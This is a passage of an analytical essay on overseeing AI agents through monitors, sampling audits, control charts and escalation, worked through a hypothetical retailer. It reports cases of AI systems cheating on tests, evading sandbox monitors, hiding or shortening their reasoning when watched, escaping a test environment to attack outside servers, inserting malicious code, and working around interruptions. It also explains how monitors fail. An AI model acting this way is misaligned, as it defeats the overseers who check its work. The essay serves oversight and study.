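Here, about 7% of the monitor's flags are correct. If the reviewers take flags in random order and judge each one correctly, they will find about 74 bad changes a day, compared with an average of one in a random sample of the firm's actions. So the monitor is very useful even though most of its flags are wrong. However, checking its flags takes up all the reviewers' time.

A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 5,075 flags a day, and fewer than 2% would be correct. Reviewers who can check 1,000 flags a day would get through a fifth of them and find about 16 bad changes. To keep the number of flags within that limit at 80% recall, the false-alarm rate has to stay below roughly 0.92%.

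The retailer could set a higher threshold for flagging. If that cut recall to 60% and the false alarm rate to 0.2%, the monitor would raise about 260 flags, almost a quarter of them correct, and reviewers could spend the time saved on 740 reviews on other work. This setting is better for drift with a single cause, because reviewers need only a few examples to find the faulty instruction. It is worse if the aim is to stop every payment to a thief.

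Narrowing the search helps more. All 100 bad changes occur among the 10,000 actions of the supplier-payments unit, so a monitor with the original error rates that read only that unit's actions would produce 80 correct flags and 99 false ones. But a firm can narrow the search only if it knows where to look, and drift A is a new kind of bad action. The 80% recall is also optimistic for drift A, because the retailer would have measured it on kinds of fraud it already knew.

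Anthropic's monitors check for a list of concerns, including severe departures from what the user wanted and attempts to weaken security. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, proposes that they also flag anything that seems odd or has no clear explanation. This would make them more likely to catch a new kind of fraud, but it would also produce more false alarms.

A second filter, like Anthropic's, reduces the reviewers' load. Suppose it removes 95% of the retailer's false alarms but also a fifth of the correct flags. The reviewers would then receive 50 false alarms and 64 bad changes. They could comfortably handle these 114 cases, but the recall of the whole process would fall from 80% to 64%. The loss can be much greater: by thezvi's reading of the August figures, Anthropic's second stage cut false alarms about 185-fold but discarded most of the correct flags in two of the tests.

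The last loss occurs when human reviewers dismiss correct warnings. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, and at the end of August it was still tightening the criteria for dismissing one. Reviewers at the retailer who had found 13 flags in a row to be harmless would be tempted to dismiss the fourteenth too.

None of this deals with drift that appears only in aggregate. In drift B, a monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate for wrong return reasons would produce about 1,395 flags a day before the change and 1,474 after it. The retailer could detect this rise from the daily count, without anyone reviewing the flagged cases. Chance moves a daily count of that size by about 37 in either direction, so the rise would be doubtful after one day and clear after a week. However, an increase in the false-alarm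 rate from 1% to 1.08% would produce the same rise, so the retailer would have to check some cases to learn whether the agents or the monitor had changed.

Anthropic uses hierarchical summarization to find patterns that nobody has thought to count. A model summarizes single interactions and then summarizes the summaries. This can reveal harm that exists only across many interactions, such as a click farm, where each request looks innocent. The retailer might have noticed this way that its agents were waiving return deadlines week after week, if the first summaries had mentioned the deadlines.

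### When a second monitor helps

Two monitors can do better than one if they miss different things. If each catches 80% of bad actions and their misses are independent, only 4% (20% × 20%) will get past both. If they miss the same cases, the second adds nothing and 20% still get through. Models share many of their errors, so the combined miss rate usually falls between 4% and 20%. With a correlation of 0.4 between the monitors' misses, it would be about 10%.

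The extra recall requires more reviews. If either monitor can raise a flag and their false alarms are independent too, the retailer gets 96 correct flags and about 1,988 false ones, twice what the reviewers can examine. If both monitors must agree, it gets 64 correct flags and about ten false ones. The first rule suits changes of bank details, where a miss is expensive, and the second suits return reasons.

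In its April update, Anthropic says that agents which rarely misbehave can help oversee others, provided their failures are independent. Anthropic's monitors in August were older models than some of the agents they monitored, while OpenAI used its most capable model. A strong monitor recognizes more misbehavior, and an older one may be less likely to fail at the same time as the agent, but neither company's published results show which advantage matters more.

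The retailer's monitors, like its checkers, would be more independent if they used different evidence. One monitor could read the agents' records, and the other could compare the payment system's account numbers with the phone company's log of calls to suppliers. The retailer can measure how much their misses overlap by planting 100 known bad cases and counting how many get past both. If each monitor misses 20, a count near 4 suggests that their misses are independent, while a count near 20 means that the second monitor catches almost nothing the first one misses.

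### Written reasoning as a signal

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors at OpenAI and Anthropic read it. In drift A, this reasoning could be the most useful part of the record. An agent deceived by an email has no reason to conceal what it is doing. It may write that the supplier has sent new details and that it will now update them, which would show the monitor that it skipped the phone call.

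Monitoring is harder when an agent has something to hide. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models almost universally failed when asked to deliberately control their written reasoning, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. OpenAI considers this good news because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily disguise it.

Anthropic's April update is more cautious. It expresses little confidence that any leading model's reasoning text fully explains how the model reached its answer, and says that reading this text is not a reliable way to detect harmful intent in general. It defends a weaker claim, that when a task needs many sequential steps of thought, a model that leaves those steps out of the text loses most of the benefit of writing them down. Complicated secret plans should therefore be hard to carry out unnoticed, but a simple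 bad action might need no written reasoning. In one test, Mythos Preview completed a hidden side task undetected in about 3.8% of attempts with long reasoning, while earlier models almost never did.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behavior. If a developer penalizes a model both for taking shortcuts and for writing about them in its reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning the shortcuts while still taking them. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would then overestimate how much it had improved.

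OpenAI has accidentally graded some models' reasoning during training. It found no clear loss in how well monitors could read those models, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects a loss if the training pressure is strong enough. A technical error at Anthropic exposed the reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, and the effect is unknown. So the mistake doesn't automatically do harm, but both companies made it while trying to avoid it. Google DeepMind is preparing for the possibility that models' reasoning stops being readable, and expects to rely more on containing agents and monitoring their actions.

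The retailer doesn't train models, but it could create a milder version of the same pressure. If it kept rewriting the agents' instructions until the monitor raised fewer flags, it might end up with instructions that only make agents write less about doubtful steps. It can guard against this by judging new instructions on outcomes, such as unconfirmed bank changes, and not on the number of flags.

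### Whether a monitor is amplification

For the firm as a whole, a monitor is amplification in Beer's sense, because the same 20 people find 74 bad changes a day instead of one. It is also attenuation for the reviewers, who now see only the 1% of actions that the monitor flags. They may never see a kind of bad action that the monitor doesn't recognize, unless they also check some unflagged actions at random.

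A monitor is also an AI system, and its behavior can change. A supplier can update its model, someone can edit its instructions, and a thief's email can mislead it. Anthropic says it regularly changes the filters in its second stage without testing how the changes affect recall. At the retailer, that would be an unapproved change to a control.

An AI monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a lapse that lasted eleven months. As rud.is explains, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of their flags, so the missing flags raised no alarm. On a dashboard, a monitor that is off looks the same as one that has found nothing to flag. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

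The monitor therefore needs a named owner, tests before each update, and permission to hold an action but not to edit records. Checking the monitor is easier than checking the agents, and needn't require an endless series of further monitors, because the retailer can plant cases to which it already knows the answer. If it plants 20 a day, using dummy suppliers so that no money moves, a monitor with 80% recall should catch about 80 of the 100 cases planted in a working week, give or take four. If the monitor catches 60, something has changed, and if it catches none, it is probably switched off. The roughly 16 planted cases that it flags for review each day would also show how often reviewers dismiss correct flags.

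## Sampling and independent audit

Planted cases show whether a monitor still catches the faults that someone thought to plant. To find other faults, someone has to look closely at the agents' ordinary work. Stafford Beer's viable system model has a separate channel for this job, which he called System Three-Star (3*) because it serves System Three, daily management.

A report to daily management might reduce a day's 10,000 actions in the supplier-payments unit to three numbers: the number of payments, their total value and the share that went out on time. The audit channel bypasses whoever compiles those numbers and, at irregular intervals, provides detailed information about very few cases. At the retailer, a reviewer might pick one payment, read the email that led to it, check the phone company's log for the confirming call, and ask the supplier whether the money arrived.

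Irregular timing keeps people from preparing for a check. An agent's managers might tidy up before an inspection they expected, though the agent itself is unlikely to. A thief who learned that reviewers always take the morning's cases could send every email in the afternoon. Staff can still know that reviewers will look at some payments, as Espejo and Gill recommend, without knowing which ones.

### Who chooses the cases

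Accountants and AI evaluators also look directly at the work, but they answer to different people:

| Kind of check | Who chooses the cases | Who pays | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer's audit channel | Daily management | The firm | Daily management |
| Internal audit | The auditors, within a plan the board approves | The firm | The board and senior managers |
| External audit | An outside accounting firm | The firm | Shareholders see the opinion, the board sees the details |
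| Outside evaluation of an AI model | The evaluator, as far as its access allows | The evaluator, a government or the developer | Anyone, if the evaluator publishes |

COSO's monitoring component allows all of these, but they aren't interchangeable. External auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors. They would care about drift A if each of its 100 bad changes a day diverted $2,000, because the loss would reach $73 million in a year. They would probably never look at the wrong return reasons in drift B. Outside evaluators usually test a model on tasks of their own, without the retailer's instructions, tools or customers.

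Whoever chooses which cases to audit needs a complete list of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company overlooked one of the four incidents in which its models reached real computer systems. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access, but that list was incomplete. Anthropic found the missing transcripts while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The outside review therefore helped before METR had read anything, because Anthropic had to check what it was handing over.

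The retailer can avoid a similar gap by drawing its sample from the payment system's list of transactions. A sample drawn from the agents' logs could never include a payment that an agent failed to log.

### How many bad actions pass before a reviewer finds one

Let c be coverage and d the reviewers' recall. A bad action comes to light only if a reviewer examines it and recognizes it, which has probability cd if reviewers pick cases at random. The chance that N bad actions all escape is (1 − cd)^N. For small cd this is close to e^(−cdN), which falls to 5% when

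N ≈ ln 20 / (cd) ≈ 3 / (cd).

If reviewers check 1% of changes and recognize every bad one they check, it takes 300 bad changes (N) to give them a 95% chance of finding at least one. Drift A produces 100 bad changes a day, so they reach that point after three days. They have an even chance after 69 bad changes, which takes less than a day.

The formula counts bad actions, not days, so sampling takes longer to catch rare harms. A fault that occurs once a week must also occur about 300 times to have the same chance of being caught, which would take almost six years. If one occurrence could ruin the firm, sampling 1% of actions offers no real protection, and the firm needs a limit that stops the action beforehand.

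How often reviewers recognize a bad change (recall) matters as much as the share of changes they review (coverage). If reviewers recognized bad changes only as often as Anthropic's paid testers refused dangerous commands, 13.6% of the time, about 2,200 bad changes would pass over 22 days before the reviewers had a 95% chance of catching at least one. If every reviewer accepts a supplier's email as sufficient confirmation, recall for drift A is zero and a larger sample won't help.

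Coverage is easier to raise where the firm already suspects a problem. Suppose the retailer makes 500 changes of bank details a day, including the 100 bad ones. Reviewers who examine 100 of the 500 have 20% coverage, and a 95% chance of catching at least one bad change by the time 14 have occurred. This review takes only a tenth of their time.

The formula also assumes that reviewers pick single actions. If they instead pick a few agents and read everything those agents did that day, they can see how one step led to another, but they may take much longer to find a single faulty agent. Suppose the retailer has 500 agents that each take 200 actions a day, and the reviewers read the full day's work of five. If one faulty agent makes all 100 of each day's bad changes, the reviewers have a 1% chance of picking it on any day. They would need about 300 days to be 95% likely to find it, by which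 time it would have made 30,000 bad changes.

Bad actions may well cluster like this. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on more than 20,000 agents, built on six models, to see whether agents copy one another's cheating. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The agents in these experiments could see one another's work, so bad actions might cluster less among agents with separate records. The retailer could check single actions at random until it finds a bad one, then read everything done by that agent and by the agents that share its notes.

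### What a clean sample supports

Auditors often test a control by examining a few dozen items and hoping to find no exceptions. If the true rate of exceptions were 5%, the chance of finding none in 59 items would be 0.95^59, or just under 5%. So an auditor who finds no exceptions in 59 items can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%.

Five percent of the retailer's actions is 5,000 a day. During drift A, when 0.1% of actions are bad, an auditor who picked 59 at random would find no bad ones 94% of the time. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditor would need a clean sample of about 3,000 actions, by the same arithmetic as before (3 divided by 0.001).

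A sample of 59 items can still be enough if it comes from the right population. If the auditor drew it from the 500 daily changes of bank details, it would include about 12 bad ones, and an auditor who checked the phone log would have about a two-in-a-million chance of finding none. Auditors should therefore report which actions were eligible for the sample as well as how many they examined.

### Detecting a changed rate

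Drift B shows up only in the count of errors, which rises from 0.5% of actions to 0.6%. To test for such a change, the retailer has to choose how often it will tolerate a false alarm and how often it wants to catch a real rise. With old rate p₀ and new rate p₁, a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection (its power) needs a sample of

n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

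The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. For drift B, n is about 33,000, or 33 days of work for all 20 reviewers. They would expect to find 165 errors in that sample at the old rate and 198 at the new rate, and they would raise the alarm at about 187. By then drift B would have added 3,300 wrong reasons to the firm's records.

The number of reviews needed depends mostly on the size of the change, because the formula divides by its square. If the error rate had doubled to 1%, about 1,600 reviews would have been enough, which is less than two days' work.

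Even 33,000 is optimistic, because the formula assumes the old rate is known exactly. If the retailer had to estimate it from an earlier sample of the same size, it would need about 68,000 reviews before the change and another 68,000 after. Reviewers' mistakes also increase the required sample. If they wrongly mark 0.5% of correct reasons as errors, it nearly doubles to about 64,000, even with the old rate known.

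Comparing return reasons with customers' messages is a poor use of reviewers' time. A program that could do this reliably would get through 33,000 actions in eight hours, and the reviewers would then only need to check the program on a small sample.

### Control charts and running totals

A firm rarely knows when a drift began, so it needs a test it can apply every day. The oldest such test is the control chart, which the engineer Walter Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s. The firm plots each day's count and investigates when a point falls outside set limits, usually three standard deviations from the average. The retailer's reviewers find five wrong return reasons on an average day, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so a count of 12 or more would raise an alarm. Without drift, an alarm occurs by chance about once every six months. During drift B, the first alarm comes after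 about 50 days on average.

The chart is slow because it judges each day's count separately. A week of sevens and eights is suspicious, but no day in it crosses the limit. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy, the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Each day the firm subtracts a reference value from the count and adds the difference to a running total, resetting the total to zero if it falls below. For drift B, a suitable reference is 5.5, halfway between the old and new averages. Counts of 7, 4, 8 and 6 would give totals of 1.5, 0, 2.5 and 3. The total keeps falling back toward zero at the old average but tends to climb once the average rises to the new one.

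If the retailer raises an alarm when the total reaches 14, standard approximations give about one false alarm every six months, as with the control chart, but the CUSUM detects drift B after about three weeks instead of seven. Raising the threshold to 20 reduces false alarms to about one every 20 months but delays detection to about five weeks. The retailer therefore has to weigh more wasted investigations against another two weeks of bad records. It can reduce both false alarms and detection time only by examining more actions or judging them more accurately.

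The control chart is still worth keeping because it is simple and would usually flag a sudden tripling of the error rate on the first day.

False alarms also add up across measures. If the retailer ran 100 such charts, 25 for each unit, and each gave one false alarm every six months, somebody would have to investigate one about every two days. The error rate may also rise with the season, even though the agents are working exactly as before. After the holidays, for example, customers return more gifts without explaining why. The retailer could compare January with the previous January, but its agents may have run on a different model then.

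### Reviewing actions that nobody flagged

The retailer could look for bad actions its monitor misses by reserving 100 of its 1,000 daily reviews for a random sample of unflagged actions. This covers 0.1% of them, so about 3,000 missed bad actions occur before reviewers are 95% likely to find one. If the monitor catches 80 of the 100 bad changes a day in drift A, the other 20 take 150 days to reach 3,000. That delay hardly matters, because the flags have already exposed the problem. But if the monitor misses all 100, the random reviews will probably find one within 30 days, whereas reviewers who read only flagged actions would have to wait for suppliers to complain. With fewer reviews left for flagged cases, reviewers would find about seven fewer bad changes per day among them.

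Random reviews also help check the firm's estimate of the monitor's recall. The UK government's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to measure how often models cheat in its evaluations. It compared the monitor's verdicts with cases of cheating that people had identified by hand, and it treats the monitor's figures as lower bounds because some cases may have gone undetected.

Reading records closely can reveal much more cheating than a quick search. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026), whose company Dreadnode sells security products, individually audited 1,518 records of 22 models attempting cybersecurity exercises. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successful attempts involved cheating, such as searching the internet for the published answer. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. Some of the difference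 must come from the models and settings, since the earlier audits examined other runs, and the 0.3% also includes failed attempts.

Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat, and in the strictest version listed the forbidden methods. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test's infrastructure. A monitor built to catch web searches would have overstated the improvement.

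A monitor's recall can also change when the firm replaces the agents' model. In one of AISI's simulations, models tried to get out of a sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. Ifeng's *AI Learns "Mental Arithmetic" and Can Dodge Monitoring?* (2026, in Chinese) reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version with the safeguards off. Although a retailer's agents are not trying to escape, a recall of 80% measured with last year's model may no longer hold.

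### Audits at a single point in time

Janssen argues that a point-in-time audit is "in the wrong class" as the only oversight for agents that choose their own steps, because the audit happens once while the agents keep producing new behavior. Janssen presents this as an application of Ashby's law, not a proof.

The law doesn't establish the claim. A single fixed response can be enough if it works against every disturbance, as a tortoise's shell does, and an auditor can confirm in one visit that it is in place. If the retailer's payment system refuses unconfirmed changes of bank details, the auditor can test this by attempting one and seeing it rejected. Because ordinary software follows the same rule every time, the auditor learns more from a few well-chosen attempts than from 59 random payments, and the result holds until someone alters the software.

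The claim is much stronger for the agents' own behavior because of the delay before an audit. If drift A begins at a random time between annual audits, an average of about 18,000 bad changes occur before the next audit starts. Reviewers who sample 1% of actions every day, and recognize every bad change they see, find the first after an average of 100 bad changes. The retailer could save a year's 365,000 reviews for December and find drift A with near certainty, but most of the money would already be lost.

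Accountants distinguish a report on controls on one date from a report on how they operated over several months. An auditor who samples from the whole year can find that confirmations stopped in March. That helps the retailer recover money and correct its accounts, but it doesn't limit losses as they happen.

An audit can quickly go out of date when the model changes. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in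 62.8%.

Models from the same supplier can cheat at very different rates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, while two Gemini 4 models that Gray Swan reported on within a week of each other cheated in 18.6% and 8.0%. These rates are imprecise, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. They also come from scenarios designed to offer a way to cheat, so they don't predict how many of the retailer's refunds would go wrong. But an auditor who had approved the agents on one model would have little basis for approving them on another.

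New models aren't always better, either. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this model carried out unauthorized attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI ran it without the classifiers that normally block such activity, and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's results. Rankings also depend on the test. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads, such as an email, contains instructions meant to hijack it. Drift A begins with a thief's email, so the retailer should give the prompt injection results more weight than the cheating results.

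The retailer should therefore sample its agents' actions every day, retest the agents before any change of model or instructions, and use annual audits to examine things that change slowly, such as who has authority to stop a unit and whether the board receives the figures it asked for. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues make a similar division in *Loss of Oversight* for AI developers, who audit models before deployment, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards.

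### Tests and real work

Tests have an advantage over reviews of real work because a computer can run and score them. Overnight, the retailer could give a new model 3,000 invented requests to change bank details. If the model handled every one correctly, its failure rate on such requests would be below 0.1% at 95% confidence. The reviewers would need three days to gather the same evidence.

That conclusion carries over to real work only if the agents behave the same way there as in tests, and many models now suspect when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Ifeng reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

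A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a narrower measure from Anthropic, which looked inside the model for signs that suspicion of a test had influenced a choice. Anthropic found them in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about the size or direction of that influence, which is what an auditor most needs to know. If suspicion makes a model more careful, tests understate the faults in its work, but a model that thinks nothing is real might also take risks it would otherwise avoid.

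In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project during an AISI security test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation.

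Good conduct is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models behaved better in the same scenario, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of the test. Because both explanations predict the same test results, only observations of ordinary work, where the model has no particular reason to suspect a test, can distinguish between them.

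The retailer can make those observations easily because it has 100,000 real actions a day to choose from. It should build its tests from copies of old cases, including their typos, since agents can easily recognize an invented supplier with perfect records. Then it can compare the error rate in tests with the rate in randomly sampled work. If agents confirm every test change by phone but skip the call for 1% of real changes, the tests no longer represent the work. The retailer should also choose which cases to review only after the agents have finished them. According to Ifeng, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less of their reasoning when they knew they were being monitored.

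### Whom the auditors answer to

A well-drawn sample is of little use if the person who examines it can't safely report what they find. At AI laboratories, employees know the models best, and outside evaluators depend on the laboratory for access.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how difficult this can become. In July 2026, a large group of the company's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns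 or speaking out.

The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak said the company had objected to the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who worked on keeping AI models monitorable, said he believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), Wang said OpenAI had cited her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, she had asked for it to be removed, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. An OpenAI spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an evaluator, but the company did not say which policies the three had broken.

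Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and may be unable to explain the dismissal without revealing more of them. But according to the researchers' letter, internal policies on the incident "were being developed in real time", which is a problem whoever is right. Employees who deal with an outside investigator need to know beforehand what they may share. They also need someone other than their managers to decide whether they broke the rules. Internal auditors have some of this protection, because their profession's standards give the board a say in removing the head of audit.

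OpenAI and outside assessors both said they wanted the assessors to work within the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced a pilot in November with four organizations, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them during training, internal use and tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own tests capture deception and cheating.

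Critics think the access is too narrow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but many safety researchers consider the pilot far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot breaks the promise but praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. Four months inside the company should still reveal more than tests from outside. However, OpenAI had to agree to the scope, so a clean report will cover only the parts of the company that the assessors could see.

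Payment can also compromise independence. Gray Swan funds its own public tests, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but according to Faisal it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It is building 12 further benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Nvidia's results so far include some of the worst, which suggests that the relationship hasn't led Gray Swan to treat its models leniently. Evaluators who refuse developers' money need other funding, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs and the pace of new models are already straining them.

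The retailer can get much of the benefit of independence by making two of its 20 reviewers independent. Two are enough to do the 100 random reviews a day. They should report to the board, select their own cases from the payment system, and keep their posts unless the board agrees to move them. Apollo Research insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. The two reviewers need a similar right, so that they can tell the board in their report when the operations manager withholds records.

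## Escalating, stopping and repairing

After a reviewer finds a thief's account number in a supplier's record, the agents go on accepting such changes until someone with authority hears about the problem and blocks the changes. The false account numbers stay in the records until someone corrects them.

### Harm before correction

If bad actions happen at a steady rate, the number that occur before a firm stops them is

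daily rate × (days to detect + days to escalate + days to intervene).

In drift A, agents make 100 unconfirmed changes of bank details a day, and reviewers who sample 1% of all actions need three days to be 95% sure of finding one. Suppose their report then takes a day to reach a manager with authority over payments, who needs another half day to get the changes blocked. By then the agents will have made 100 × (3 + 1 + 0.5) = 450 unconfirmed changes.

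Detection accounts for 300 of the 450 bad changes, but the retailer would need nearly ten more reviewers to cut it from three days to about two. It could prevent about as many bad changes, 96, if the reviewer phoned the manager within an hour instead of writing a report. That would cost almost nothing, so escalation is the cheapest step to shorten. Intervention is the next step to shorten. If the payment system already had a switch that held every change of bank details, the manager could act in 15 minutes instead of half a day and prevent another 49 bad changes.

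The three-day figure is conservative. Reviewers find the first bad change after one day on average, which makes the total 250. Escalation and intervention then account for 150 of that total, more than half.

Drift B also adds 100 errors a day, but reviewers need about three weeks to detect it from a running total of their counts. By then the agents have entered about 2,100 extra wrong return reasons, and each day's delay in escalating the problem adds only 100 more. For slow, minor drift, the retailer should spend its money on detection.

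### Beer's alarm channel

Bad news usually reaches the top of a firm through several managers, each of whom may shorten it, soften it or hold it until the next meeting. Beer therefore gave his model an alarm channel that carries severe signals from operations straight to the people who set policy. He called these signals "algedonic", from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. Like pain, they need attention before anyone has worked out the cause.

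In Beer's plan for Chile, a warning about a factory went first to the factory's own managers. If they did not solve the problem within an agreed period, the warning went automatically to the level above, so they could not hide an unsolved problem from their superiors.

Telukunta and colleagues propose a version for AI agents, in which the most serious alerts skip the usual tiers and page the accountable executive directly. The retailer could use both designs. A payment to an unconfirmed account should trigger a page immediately, at any hour, with a second person on call in case the first doesn't answer. An alert about a steady rise in late refunds can go to the operations manager with a two-week timer, after which it goes to whoever owns the returns policy.

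The best trigger is an essential variable leaving its limits, measured without relying on the agents' own reports. For the retailer, triggers might include money going to an account that nobody confirmed by phone, a day's refunds reaching their cap, an agent trying to change its own permissions, or a monitor missing every planted case in a day. A supplier's complaint about a missing payment should also set off the alarm if nobody resolves it within a few hours.

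People stop responding to an alarm that is usually false. If the retailer connects 50 conditions to the alarm, and each gives a false alarm once every 100 days, it can expect 45 false alarms in 90 days. If one real emergency occurs in the same period, only about 2% of the alarms are real, and the executive will soon silence the phone. With five conditions that each give a false alarm once every 500 days, the retailer can expect about one false alarm for each real one. However, the other 45 conditions then have to go through slower channels, and one of them may matter.

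A single fault can also set off many alarms. Telukunta and colleagues imagine an agent that mistakes a harmless login problem for a stolen password and records the theft in notes that other agents read. Those agents lock accounts and quarantine devices, and the staff receive thousands of separate, plausible tickets. An alarm on the total rate of lockouts would instead present the lockouts to staff as one problem.

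Alarms also depend on someone recognizing that an odd event is serious. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, describe what outside investigators learned about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. About 1,200 agents had collaborated on a message board. An internal team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the company missed that chance and later ones to spot the wider activity. An alarm channel would have helped only if the team had thought one agent's messages were serious enough to report.

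Agents could raise alarms too, since they see every case, but their judgment is uneven. Gardhouse and colleagues report that in Anthropic's first vending machine trial, Claude offered to deliver products in person. When someone pointed out that it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team as if there were an emergency. The retailer could send agents' alarms to a reviewer first, with a 15-minute timer.

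### Three kinds of escalation

Internal control, AI laboratories' safety policies and incident response (how computer security and operations teams handle attacks and outages) all include escalation, but for different kinds of problems.

| | Internal control | Incident response | Laboratories' safety policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A missing or faulty control | Signs of an attack or outage | A dangerous capability or a model's misconduct |
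| Who hears | The responsible manager, then senior managers and the board if it is serious | Whoever is on call | Safety staff, then the company's leaders |
| First response | Judge the severity and plan a correction | Contain the damage | Add safeguards, restrict the model or pause work |
| Usual pace | Weeks or months | Minutes or hours | Varies with the risk |

The retailer should handle drift A as an incident, because the person on call can block changes to bank details before anyone knows why the agents accept them. Internal control suits drift B, which needs a lasting correction more than a quick one. It also suits the later stages of drift A, when someone has to check that the new control works. Incident response can miss drift, because somebody has to declare an incident and drift often looks like ordinary work.

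AI laboratories' policies have focused on what a model can do, such as help someone build a weapon. Misconduct by their own agents has led the laboratories to add rules for incidents. Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* that OpenAI updated its framework for reporting misaligned behavior after six new cases came to light. Forlini (2026) notes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that these were the first reports OpenAI published under that framework. Such reports help other firms learn from an incident, but they don't prevent the original harm.

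OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models in late September, for the second time since July, according to *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026). So a company under heavy commercial pressure can use its authority to stop. A laboratory can save a half-trained model and resume later, though it loses time and its computers sit idle, but the retailer's customers and suppliers won't wait in the same way.

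### Authority to stop

An agent rewarded in training for finishing tasks might learn to work around interruptions. Nannini and colleagues list this evasion among the problems that agents pose for human oversight under EU law.

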